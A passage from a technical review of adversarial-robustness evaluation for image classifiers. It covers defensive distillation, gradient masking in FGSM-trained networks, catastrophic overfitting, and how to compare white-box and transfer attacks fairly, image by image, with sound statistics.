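*Extending Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2017) acknowledges that transfer attacks and stronger direct attacks defeated the original method. The new version keeps T = 1 throughout. It runs the first network 20 times on each training image, switching off random neurons each time, and measures how much the logits vary. The second network has an extra "outlier" class, and its training labels give this class more probability when the first network was less certain. This is meant to make the second network classify adversarial images either correctly or as outliers.

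The researchers checked for gradient masking with transfer attacks from surrogates that had the same design and training data as the defended network. Some surrogates had the new defense and others had none. The transfer attacks fooled the defended network about as often as direct attacks did, which the researchers took as a sign that masking was less likely. The transfer attacks did not beat the direct ones, but rates this similar are not very reassuring, because direct attacks usually do clearly better than transfers from an undefended surrogate.

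The tests covered only MNIST, and Papernot and McDaniel called them preliminary. Accuracy on clean images was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for the undefended network. Carlini and Wagner's attack could still bypass the defense when κ was between 2 and 2.5. Five years later, *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) described the extension much as its designers had, including their point that the defender doesn't need to generate adversarial examples.

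The original mismatch between temperatures reappeared, without the second network or the soft labels, in Xuan, Yang and Li's *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025). They trained CIFAR-10 networks at various temperatures and attacked them at T = 1 with a budget of 8/255. They argued that attacking at T = 1 would keep the gradients from shrinking, but after training at a high temperature it shrinks them. One design had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD when trained at T = 1, and 94.29% when trained at T = 100.

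Most of that increase came between T = 10, where accuracy under PGD was 0.56%, and T = 30, where it was 91.09%. Rounding could produce this jump, because a logit gap of 5 in an ordinary network would become about 50 at T = 10 and 150 at T = 30, and the rounding limit lies between those two values. Xuan and colleagues instead think that high-temperature training leaves no wrong class closer than the rest, so the gradient points towards all of them at once. They concede that their networks are not robust to attacks that aim for a particular class.

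Their own results show that the PGD figure overstates the T = 100 network's robustness. Carlini and Wagner's attack, with the same budget, reduced that network's accuracy to 37.32%. Even that figure is probably far too high, because the attack was weaker than PGD on the network trained at T = 1, leaving it with 19.19% accuracy when PGD had reduced it to zero.

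## FGSM-trained networks exposed by perturbations from undefended ones

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to a network's training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues craft these examples with PGD, which needs a new gradient for every step. FGSM needs only one gradient, which made one-step training the practical choice for ImageNet. In 2017, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained an ImageNet network on one-step examples, and it resisted one-step attacks well. Tramèr and colleagues fooled this network more often with images crafted on undefended networks than with images crafted by the same attack from the defended network's own gradients.

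Unlike distillation, which made gradients vanish, one-step training left gradients that were larger than before but pointed in unhelpful directions.

### Two ways to reduce the training loss

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss small on the worst allowed image. FGSM training replaces the worst image with the one that FGSM returns:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}(\theta), y)\big]$$

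The weights appear twice in this formula. They determine how the network classifies the FGSM image, and they also determine which image FGSM produces. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a flexible enough network can therefore reach a very low training loss in two ways. One is to become robust, so that no allowed image has a high loss:

$$L(\theta^*, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta^*, x', y) \;\approx\; 0$$

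The other is to make FGSM return harmless images while harmful ones remain within the budget:

$$L(\theta^*, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta^*, x', y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a *degenerate minimum*. The one-pixel classifier described earlier behaves like this. Because the training loss is low in both cases, the developer can't use it to tell which kind of network has emerged. Evaluating the network with the training attack doesn't help either. They compare the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer didn't intend.

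In ordinary overfitting, a network would learn only to recognize its own FGSM images, and those images should still fool other networks. In a degenerate minimum, the images themselves are weak, so they should fool other networks less often.

### The ImageNet result

The network that Kurakin and colleagues trained has a design called Inception v3. They used a variant of FGSM called Step-LL, which moves the image towards the class that the network considers least likely, y_LL:

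$$x' = x - \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\right)$$

They had found this variant the most effective for adversarial training on ImageNet. Training used perturbations of up to 16 brightness levels out of 256, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked the network with 16-level perturbations of 10,000 random test images.

The trained network misclassified 26.6% of images when Step-LL used its own gradients and 36.3% when Step-LL used the gradients of an undefended Inception v4. Its error rate on clean images was 22.0%, so the direct attack added fewer than 5 points and the transfer attack added about 14. Transfer attacks from three other networks gave error rates between 35.2% and 35.9%, so the result didn't depend on using Inception v4.

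A one-step attack can lose to a transfer attack for reasons other than gradient masking, so the comparison needs a control. An undefended Inception v3 can serve as one because it has the same architecture and clean error as the adversarially trained network. Step-LL using the undefended network's own gradients gave an error rate of 69.6%. Tramèr and colleagues also tried 20 transfer attacks on it, using five methods on three other networks and on the three combined, and the strongest gave 51.2%. The one-step attack therefore beat every transfer attack on the undefended network, and failed to do so only on the network trained on one-step attacks.

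They repeated the experiment with a larger design, Inception ResNet v2. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Network | No attack | Direct Step-LL | Strongest of 20 transfers | Direct Step-LL after a random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 | 80.0 |
| Inception v3, trained on Step-LL | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 | 64.8 |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 | 56.3 |
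| Inception ResNet v2, trained on Step-LL | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 | 37.5 |

Training did make both networks somewhat harder to fool by transfer. For Inception v3, the error rate under the strongest transfer attack fell from 51.2% to 40.8%. But this drop of about 10 points is much smaller than the 43-point drop under the direct attack.

Kurakin and colleagues already knew that multi-step attacks defeated their network. But they had found that perturbations from these attacks transfer poorly, and concluded that the network should be safe from an attacker without access to its weights. The transferred one-step images contradict that conclusion.

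### Why the direct attack failed

The trained network's Step-LL images were also weak against other networks. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the images made with the undefended Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those made with the trained one. For the undefended Inception ResNet v2, the error rates were 38.0% and 30.8%. Training had weakened the attack itself, as expected if the network had reached the degenerate minimum.

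Tramèr and colleagues also compared Step-LL with a multi-step attack on 1,000 images. Step-LL achieved on average 19% of the multi-step attack's loss on the undefended Inception v3, and 7% on the trained network. Since the multi-step attack may have missed the worst images, the true percentages could be lower.

The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, also fell from 0.13 to 0.02. If both attacks changed every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, a similarity of 0.13 would mean that they moved 56.5% of the values the same way, and 0.02 would mean 51%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

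A flat loss surface can't explain the failure, since the trained network's gradients were larger than the undefended network's.

The researchers also counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations would fool the trained network on the same image. They chose perturbations that followed the gradient as closely as possible, and tried up to 100 per image on 500 correctly classified images. For budgets of 10 levels or more, none of the perturbations worked on about 80% of the images, and at least 90 worked on most of the rest. The network can't be robust on all of that 80%, because the random-step attack in the table fools it on about 55% of the images it would otherwise get right.

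### Adding a random step

The sharp curvature was close to the original images, so Tramèr and colleagues moved away from each image before computing the gradient. Their attack, R+Step-LL, spends part of the budget, α, on a random step and the rest on a gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(r), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' - (\varepsilon-\alpha)\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y_{LL})\right)$$

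Each element of r comes from a normal distribution, so each pixel value is equally likely to move up or down. R+FGSM replaces the Step-LL step in R+Step-LL with an ordinary FGSM step, and both attacks need only one gradient. With α set to half the budget, R+Step-LL raised the trained Inception v3's error from 26.6% to 64.8%.

The white-box attack was then stronger than the transfer attacks, as is normally the case. When the researchers used R+Step-LL for both, the strongest transfer attack gave an error rate of 34.0%, far below the white-box attack's 64.8%. The random step made the images transfer less well, but even the strongest of the 20 transfer attacks had reached only 40.8%.

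Perturbations transferred from undefended networks originally produced an error rate of 36.3%, 9.7 points higher than the 26.6% from the direct attack. The repaired attack raised the error to at least 38 points above the original direct result, about four times the original gap. The ratio was almost the same for thermometer encoding.

The random step helped less against undefended networks. It added about 10 points to the undefended Inception v3's error, compared with 38 points for the trained one. Against the trained Inception v3, two gradient steps gave an error rate of 58.3%, below the random-step attack's 64.8%, which is the basis for the finding that the network's local gradients were worse than random directions. Against the undefended version, two gradient steps gave 86.3% and the random-step attack 80.0%. The finding doesn't extend to the trained Inception ResNet v2, on which two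 gradient steps gave 41.6% and the random-step attack 37.5%.

### Four MNIST networks

Tramèr and colleagues trained four MNIST networks on FGSM images with a budget of 0.3. Networks A, B and C are convolutional, and D is fully connected. The table gives their error rates in percent. The transfer column gives the error rate under the strongest of 12 attacks, which were made by running FGSM and two multi-step methods on an undefended network of each of the four designs.

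| Trained network | Direct FGSM | Direct R+FGSM | Strongest of 12 transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 14.8 | 10.8 |
| B | 11.6 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| C | 3.7 | 17.1 | 29.3 |
| D | 25.5 | 47.5 | 32.5 |

Networks A, C and D show reversals. The random step restored the normal order on A and D. On C it raised the direct error from 3.7% to 17.1%, still well below the 29.3% from transfer, so the gradient attack was inadequate even with that step.

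Network D resisted the attacks least, but attacking it directly also gave the least misleading result. The researchers found that its loss was close to linear. On the trained version of D, FGSM reached 16% of the loss that a strong multi-step attack reached, compared with 0% on A and C after rounding.

White-box attacks are stronger than black-box ones on network B, as is normal, probably because the network includes input dropout, which deletes a random fifth of the pixels each time the network sees an image during training. This changes the gradient from one pass to the next, so the network trains on a wider range of FGSM perturbations and has more difficulty learning to make them all weak. To test this, Tramèr and colleagues retrained the network without input dropout. Direct FGSM then gave an error rate of only 4.3%, while FGSM images from an undefended network C gave 17.9% and direct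 R+FGSM gave 40.6%.

This is good evidence about B, since one layer made the difference. Adding input dropout to A, C and D helped only slightly and slowed training considerably, so it was not a general solution. The researchers preferred ensemble adversarial training, which uses examples crafted on other, fixed networks.

The black-box attack also did slightly better than the white-box attack on one undefended network. FGSM images made with undefended network D fooled undefended network B 85.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% for images made with B's own gradients. A difference of 0.9 points between one-step attacks is not enough to establish masking.

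### When the transfer attack also failed

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that black-box attacks were slightly more effective than white-box attacks on an FGSM-trained MNIST network. Two years later, Papernot and colleagues attacked FGSM-trained MNIST networks both directly and through a surrogate trained on the target's labels. The surrogate attack was much more effective than the direct one, but only for one of the two perturbation budgets they used in training.

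| Training ε | Attack ε | Direct FGSM success (%) | Transfer success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12 | 38.54 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29 | 71.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56 | 10.30 |

They concluded that training on small perturbations only masks the gradients, and that training on larger ones prevents the black-box attack. The second conclusion is doubtful because Tramèr and colleagues trained all of their MNIST networks on perturbations of 0.3, and transfer attacks still raised the error of three of them to between 10.8% and 32.5%.

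Weaker surrogates may explain the difference. Papernot and colleagues trained their surrogates on small, mostly synthetic datasets, while Tramèr and colleagues used the target's full training set and tried several designs. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, FGSM images fooled trained network C between 9.8% and 29.3% of the time, depending on which undefended network they came from.

The last row of the table also suggests a weak surrogate. At an attack budget of 0.4, the direct attack found adversarial examples for 29.56% of the images, while the transfer attack succeeded on only 10.30%. FGSM fooled the surrogate on 99.48% of images, but the perturbations often failed to transfer.

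But a surrogate built the same way succeeded 71.25% of the time against the network trained at 0.15, at the same attack budget. Training at 0.3 may therefore have made the other network more robust as well as harder to imitate. Both attacks took a single step, so a success rate of 1.31% doesn't establish how robust that network was.

Surrogates can also come from the defended network's own training run. In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) saved a copy of the network after each pass through the training data, ran FGSM on every copy, and tested the resulting images on the final network. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the final network did worse on images from early copies than on images from later ones. These surrogates have the same design and training method as the final network and need no extra training. The result is also consistent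 with the degenerate minimum, since FGSM lost strength as training went on.

Their proposed defense trains the network on images generated from its own saved copies as well as from its current gradients. They scored it by its lowest accuracy over FGSM images from all the copies, which was 79.28% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-100, this score rose from 65.43% at 8/255 to 67.41% at 16/255. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. The increase means FGSM missed adversarial examples at the larger budget, and the defense may well mask gradients too.

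### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training became popular again in 2020, when Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that FGSM training with a random starting point could be an alternative to PGD training that takes less compute. They also identified its main failure, *catastrophic overfitting*. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe how accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly falls to about 0%, often within a single pass through the training data. Meanwhile, accuracy under FGSM rises and can exceed accuracy on clean images.

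*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) reports an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network with 88.6% accuracy on clean images, 78.4% under FGSM and 0.0% under 50-step PGD. In an early example of the problem, Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST network A on R+FGSM images. It reached over 90% accuracy on such images but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD, so the random step that made the one-step attack effective again didn't make one-step training robust to PGD.

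Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in detail by saving a CIFAR-10 network every 100 training batches. Between two of these copies, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Tramèr and colleagues made the same kind of measurement on ImageNet, and Pan's results show the network moving into something very like their degenerate minimum.

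Weak multi-step attacks also missed the collapse. Robust accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while accuracy under the ten-step version collapsed. Three such steps can move a pixel value at most 6/255 from its starting point, less than the budget of 8/255. An evaluator who compared the three-step attack with a good transfer attack would probably find the transfer attack stronger, but one who used ten steps might not.

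Pan also tested why training doesn't undo the damage. The software keeps a running average of the weights during training, and this average stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan tested networks along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost between 69% and 77% of its accuracy under PGD. Because the robust and collapsed networks had similar training losses, with no barrier between them, training put almost no pressure on the weights to return.

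Teymourian and colleagues found a simple sign of the same condition. When they ran FGSM on a collapsed network with different step sizes, accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255, so a small step fooled the network on many images where a larger step in the same direction failed. They call this *epsilon overfitting* and attribute it to training with one fixed step size. The network learns to classify images at the distance the training attack reaches but can still misclassify them at shorter distances.

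They also propose an early warning that adds almost no computation. For a randomly shifted image x′ and the training attack's step δ, it measures

$$\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x'+\delta, y)\right)$$

The two gradients are similar if the loss is nearly linear along the step, and training computes most of what is needed for both. In one FGSM run, their similarity began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Pan saw the similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fall over 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, which gave a somewhat longer warning.

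Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost nearly all the features it had learned to share between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a chosen answer. On this view, the FGSM perturbation becomes such a pattern, and the network bases its answer on it instead of on the picture. Both accounts could be true, and neither conflicts with Pan's, which concerns how the weights move.

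### Reversals in fast-trained networks

Li and Yu reported that black-box attacks lowered accuracy more than a white-box attack on a network trained with the random-start method of Wong and colleagues. The network had 45.1% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, 31.16% on adversarial images transferred from a ResNet-18, and 0% under the query-based Square attack. Li and Yu took this as a sign of gradient masking.

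The figures probably don't all describe the same network. Li and Yu also report 41.5% accuracy for the network under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, including Square, that counts an image as robust only if all four fail. With the same network, budget and number of queries, accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than accuracy under Square, so 41.5% and 0% are incompatible. Another of their tables lists a robust accuracy of 0.00% for the random-start method. Most likely, they ran the white-box attacks on a working network and the black-box attacks on one that had collapsed.

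Their PGD-trained network shows a reversal too: its accuracy is 43.9% under PGD but only 34.05% on the ResNet-18 images and 37.9% under Square. Li and Yu nevertheless write that this network does better against black-box attacks, and take that as confirmation that its gradients are sound. It is hard to conclude anything about masking from either reversal without knowing which networks and budgets were used for each figure.

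Training runs can differ enough to cause this kind of confusion. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with over twenty methods, three times each, under identical conditions. The best one-step methods reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to PGD training with averaged weights, in less than half the training time. The random-start method averaged 43.09%, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points between runs. ELLE, which encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points.

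ELLE's average accuracy under 50-step PGD was much higher, at 47.19%, with a standard deviation of 8.82. If two of its three runs scored about the same, the averages and standard deviations imply that those two had about 47% accuracy under AutoAttack and the third had about 3%. By the same calculation, the third network had about 47% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 37% under 50-step PGD, so it would have looked fairly robust to anyone who tested it with PGD alone. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients, so the gap between the PGD and AutoAttack results doesn't show whether a black-box attack was needed to find the problem.

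Pan and Yao used accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images to choose which copy of each network to test, as is common in this field. A network with masked gradients can score well on that measure, so this selection may favor copies with masked gradients.

Pan uses the same measure to prevent collapses. When it drops more than 8 points below its best value, the training program replaces the current weights with their running average. The one-step method that Pan started from collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without this rule and in none of four with it. Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The rule doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift as well. It also depends on PGD detecting the collapse. In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness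 on the test images disappeared.

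## Making the comparison fair and reading it image by image

Li and Yu's reversals were hard to interpret because their white-box and black-box figures probably came from different networks. An evaluator can avoid this problem by fixing in advance everything except the attack, and saving the result for each image along with the two success rates.

### Matching the attacks

A fair comparison runs both attacks on the same images, chosen before either attack starts. Uesato and colleagues retested a defense that randomly resizes and pads its inputs, using 1,000 random ImageNet images. The original evaluation had used only images that every member of a fixed ensemble classified correctly, so the two accuracies differ even under the same attack.

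The comparison should use the norm and ε for which the defense claims robustness. Carlini and colleagues point out that success under another norm or a larger budget may be worth knowing but doesn't refute the claim. A large budget can also exaggerate how well perturbations transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns of this for untargeted attacks at 16/255, a common setting, and adds tests at 4/255.

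Mistakes with units can easily make the comparison unfair. Many networks rescale pixel values before the first layer, for example by dividing them by 0.25. An attack that applies ε = 0.031 to the rescaled values changes the original pixels by only 0.008, or about two brightness levels instead of eight. If only the gradient attack makes this mistake, it may well lose to the black-box attack.

Perturbed pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. On MNIST, a black pixel can only get lighter and a white one can only get darker, so an attack that ignores this limit has twice the range of values to choose from at almost every pixel.

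The attacks also need the same goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a chosen one, which is harder. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, transferred images from one undefended ImageNet network to another, VGG-16. Untargeted FGSM succeeded on 54.6% of images in one step. Four of five targeted attacks with specially designed losses succeeded on less than 23%, even with 300 steps. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet, where mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman means little, but noted that a defender should argue for robustness to untargeted ones. (A gradient attack may aim at each wrong class in turn and still count as untargeted, as long as any wrong label counts as a success.)

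Finally, both attacks need the same rule for counting success. Wang and colleagues include images the model already misclassified, while *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) excludes them. Carlini and colleagues mention a third rule, which counts any change of label as a success, even one that corrects a mistake.

The rule for counting successes can change what a success rate means. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a basic multi-step attack succeeded on 36.5% of images against VGG-16, and a much stronger attack, GRA, succeeded on 84.6%. Against an adversarially trained network, the rates were 39.7% and 49.7%. The most likely reason for the smaller gap is that this network misclassifies many of the images without any attack.

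The black-box and white-box attacks don't need equal computing time. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) limits every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes, which makes sense for ranking attacks, but someone testing a defense wants each attack at its strongest. Carlini and colleagues note that few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

### Control models

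The first control is an undefended model with the same architecture, training data and preprocessing. The gradient attack must beat the black-box attack on this model, as it did on the undefended Inception v3. If it loses, its code or settings are probably at fault, and the evaluator should fix them before testing the defended model. The control may need a smaller ε than usual, because at the usual ε both attacks may fool the model on nearly every image, making it impossible to tell which is stronger.

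Defenses often include changes that aren't meant to add robustness. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing only the protective parts and attacking what is left. If the attack still fails, the other changes are probably interfering with it.

A gradient attack can pass these tests and still fail on the defended model. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, therefore built a control that keeps most of the defense but adds a deliberate weakness. For each test image, they draw random points well inside the budget and others on its edge. They then replace only the network's last layer, training the new one to give the inner points one label and the edge points another. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every edge point is an adversarial example, and a sound attack should find one.

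This test flagged the original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses. One attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time. Its code had left the network's batch normalization layers updating their statistics, so the network changed during the attack. With those layers frozen and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack passed the test every time, and the real defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

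Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random search on each control, because a test that random search can pass is too easy. They couldn't make the test hard enough for one defense, where random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. The test also missed a bug in which the attack pushed images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, sometimes correcting the model's mistakes. It missed the bug because the control classifies every starting image correctly, so the two labels are always the same.

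### Errors that create or hide a reversal

| Error | Effect | How it shows | What is still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack stops too early | Creates a reversal | Doubling the steps raises its success rate | All black-box successes |
| Gradient attack has no random start | Creates a reversal | Adding random starts raises its success rate | All black-box successes |
| Gradient attack returns its last image instead of its best | Creates a reversal | An earlier step fooled the model and the last one didn't | All black-box successes |
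| Black-box perturbations exceed the budget | Creates a reversal | The largest change at the model's input is above ε | Only images that still fool the model after clipping |
| Transfer success counted only among images that fooled the surrogate | Creates a reversal | The two rates have different denominators | Each successful image, but not the rate |
| Best of many black-box runs against one gradient run | Creates a reversal | The gradient attack catches up when it gets as many runs | Each successful image, but not the ranking of the attacks |
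| Surrogate attack returns the clean image when it fails | Hides a reversal | Some transferred images have no perturbation | The successes; the failures show little |

If the gradient attack failed because it was run poorly, the black-box successes still count against the defense but aren't yet evidence of masking. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) reran an evaluation that had measured 48% accuracy with ten PGD steps, and got 0% with 100. They judge that an attack stopped too early if its last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss so far. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten random starting points.

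Pintor and colleagues also found that PGD returned its last image in the four most-used attack libraries, even when an earlier one had succeeded. On one defense with a very uneven loss surface, this discarded successes for 23% of images. AutoAttack returns the clean image when it fails. This is harmless in a direct attack but spoils a transfer test, because the perturbed image it discards might have fooled the defended model without fooling the surrogate.

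Running the same attack from a different library can be enough to create a reversal. Cinà and colleagues score attacks on a scale where 100% means matching the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. On ImageNet, the ℓ∞ attack APGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in its original code, which used a different loss function by default.

Resizing can push a perturbation over budget. Suppose the surrogate takes images 224 pixels wide and the defended model takes 299. Some common resizing methods, such as bicubic interpolation, give negative weights to some neighboring pixels, so a change of at most ε before enlargement can exceed ε afterwards. Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images as PNG or JPG files before testing them. PNG is safer because JPG compression alters the pixels again. With either format, the evaluator should measure the change at the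 defended model's input, clip any excess and classify the image again.

Counting only images that fooled the surrogate produced a misleading ranking in DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defenses. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, found that a one-step attack's 39% success rate was measured on 134 images, while the stronger multi-step version's 16.3% rate was measured on all 1,000. The one-step attack therefore succeeded on about 52 images and the multi-step attack on 163.

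This way of counting also discards real successes. Wang and colleagues' FGSM images fooled the surrogate 49.2% of the time and VGG-16 54.6% of the time, so at least 5.4% of the images fooled VGG-16 but not the surrogate.

Taking the best of many runs can raise an attack's measured success rate substantially. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, the best of 16 runs would average about 45%. Successes from repeated runs count because an attacker may make as many attempts as they like, but the gradient attack should get the same number of runs before anyone calls it weaker.

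### Comparing the attacks on each image

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, because a gradient attack can win overall and still miss many adversarial examples. Suppose an evaluator runs both attacks on 1,000 images:

| | Black-box attack succeeds | Black-box attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack succeeds | 400 | 150 |
| Gradient attack fails | 60 | 390 |

The gradient attack fools the model on 550 of the 1,000 images (55%) and the black-box attack on 460 (46%), so the black-box attack is not stronger overall. But it fools the model on 60 images where the gradient attack failed, which is 13% of the 450 that had seemed robust. Counting both attacks lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy from 45% to 39%.

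The overall rates can't show this, because with the same 55% and 46%, the number of images that only the black-box attack fools could be anything from 0 to 450. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, flags a defense when a query attack gives lower accuracy than the gradient attacks, so it would miss the example too.

Let c(a, i) be 1 if the model still classifies image i correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. For m images,

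$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_a c(a,i) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c(a,i)$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy under the best single attack, 45% here. The left-hand side uses the best attack for each image and gives 39%, which is the better estimate because a white-box attacker can run both attacks. Averaging over attacks, as DEEPSEC did, is a mistake because adding a weaker attack makes the model look more robust. Here the accuracies under the two attacks are 45% and 54%, so adding the second attack would raise the reported accuracy from 45% to 49.5%.

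The rule for counting success doesn't affect the 60. If the model had already misclassified 100 of the images, they would all be among the 400. Excluding them would change the success rates to 50% and 40%, but not the other three cells of the table.

Carlini and colleagues expect very few black-box-only successes when gradients are usable, and Uesato and colleagues found only two in 1,000 on a PGD-trained network. They don't give a threshold. An evaluator can judge the 60 black-box-only successes by repeating the gradient attack from new random starting points. If the repeat succeeds on most of them, the first run needed more restarts. If it succeeds on almost none, masking becomes more likely, and the evaluator should look for something the 60 images have in common.

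### When statistics matter

Showing that the gradient attack missed those 60 images doesn't require a significance test. A deterministic model gives an image the same label every time, so even one verified black-box success proves a miss. To verify a success, the evaluator reloads the saved image, checks the budget and pixel range, and runs the model exactly as it would be deployed.

Statistics matter for claims about other images, such as a claim that one attack generally succeeds more often. Both attacks ran on the same images, so the test should be a paired one. McNemar's test uses only the images on which the attacks disagree:

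$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here b is the number of images that only the first attack fooled, and c is the number that only the second fooled. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses this test to compare safety filters on the same prompts, and notes that it is more powerful than a test that treats the two results as independent. A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the example, χ² is 90²/210, or about 38.6, so the gradient attack is clearly stronger overall, though it missed 60 images that the other attack fooled.

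Suppose the black-box attack leads by 20 images in 1,000. If it alone fools 30 images and the gradient attack alone fools 10, χ² is 10, which is strong evidence that the black-box attack is better overall. If the numbers are 60 and 40, χ² is only 4, and the exact version of the test gives a p-value of about 0.057, just short of significance. *ARMOR++* (2026) uses the exact version to compare attacks on deepfake detectors.

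The 39% bound also has a sampling error when applied to other images, of about three points either way for a sample of 1,000.

Repeating an attack on the same images doesn't increase the sample size. *ARMOR++* runs each attack with three random seeds, takes a majority vote for each image, and reports the variation between seeds separately. The majority vote is reasonable for comparing typical performance, but when measuring robust accuracy, one success in three runs is enough to count the image as not robust.

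Claims about transfer attacks in general need evidence from more than one surrogate. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared surrogates that differed only in their initial random weights. Among the untargeted examples that fooled at least one target when crafted on at least one surrogate, the surrogates agreed on only 27%.

Randomized models need repeated evaluation on each image. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that such a model may label the same image correctly on one draw and wrongly on the next. If it mislabels an image on 5% of draws, 100 queries with that image have a 99% chance of producing at least one wrong label. Counting that wrong label as a successful attack would be misleading, since the model is right 95% of the time.

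The evaluator should take the final image from each attack, classify it on the same number of fresh draws, and record how often the model is wrong. With 100 draws per attack, the difference between the two error rates on one image has a standard error of up to seven percentage points. A 14-point gap on one image could therefore be chance, especially if the evaluator picked that image out of 1,000. The average gap over all the images is much more precise.

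Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the randomness to a single draw. An attack that fails even then is probably flawed. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends evaluating a deterministic version of any randomized defense, which makes the simpler image-by-image comparison possible again.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the comparison and to work out the per-image result:

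- how the evaluator chose the images, and the model's accuracy on them before any attack;
- the norm, ε, pixel range, attack goal and rule for counting success;
- the code version, loss, step size, number of steps and random starts for the gradient attack, with its success rate after doubling the steps;
- every surrogate, query limit and black-box run, including those that failed;
- both attacks' results on the control models;
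- all four counts from the image-by-image table, and the accuracy that remains when either attack may succeed;
- for a randomized model, the number of fresh draws per image and the average error rate over them.

Carlini and colleagues also ask for the source code and the exact trained model. Publishing the images on which only the black-box attack succeeded lets readers check the most important successes without running either attack.

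## Choosing surrogate models

The choice of surrogate can greatly affect how well a transfer attack works. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* describes attacks on an ImageNet classifier that first compresses each image with JPEG. At a budget of 4/255, the success rate was 19.4% with one surrogate and 82.2% with another.

### Usable gradients and similar errors

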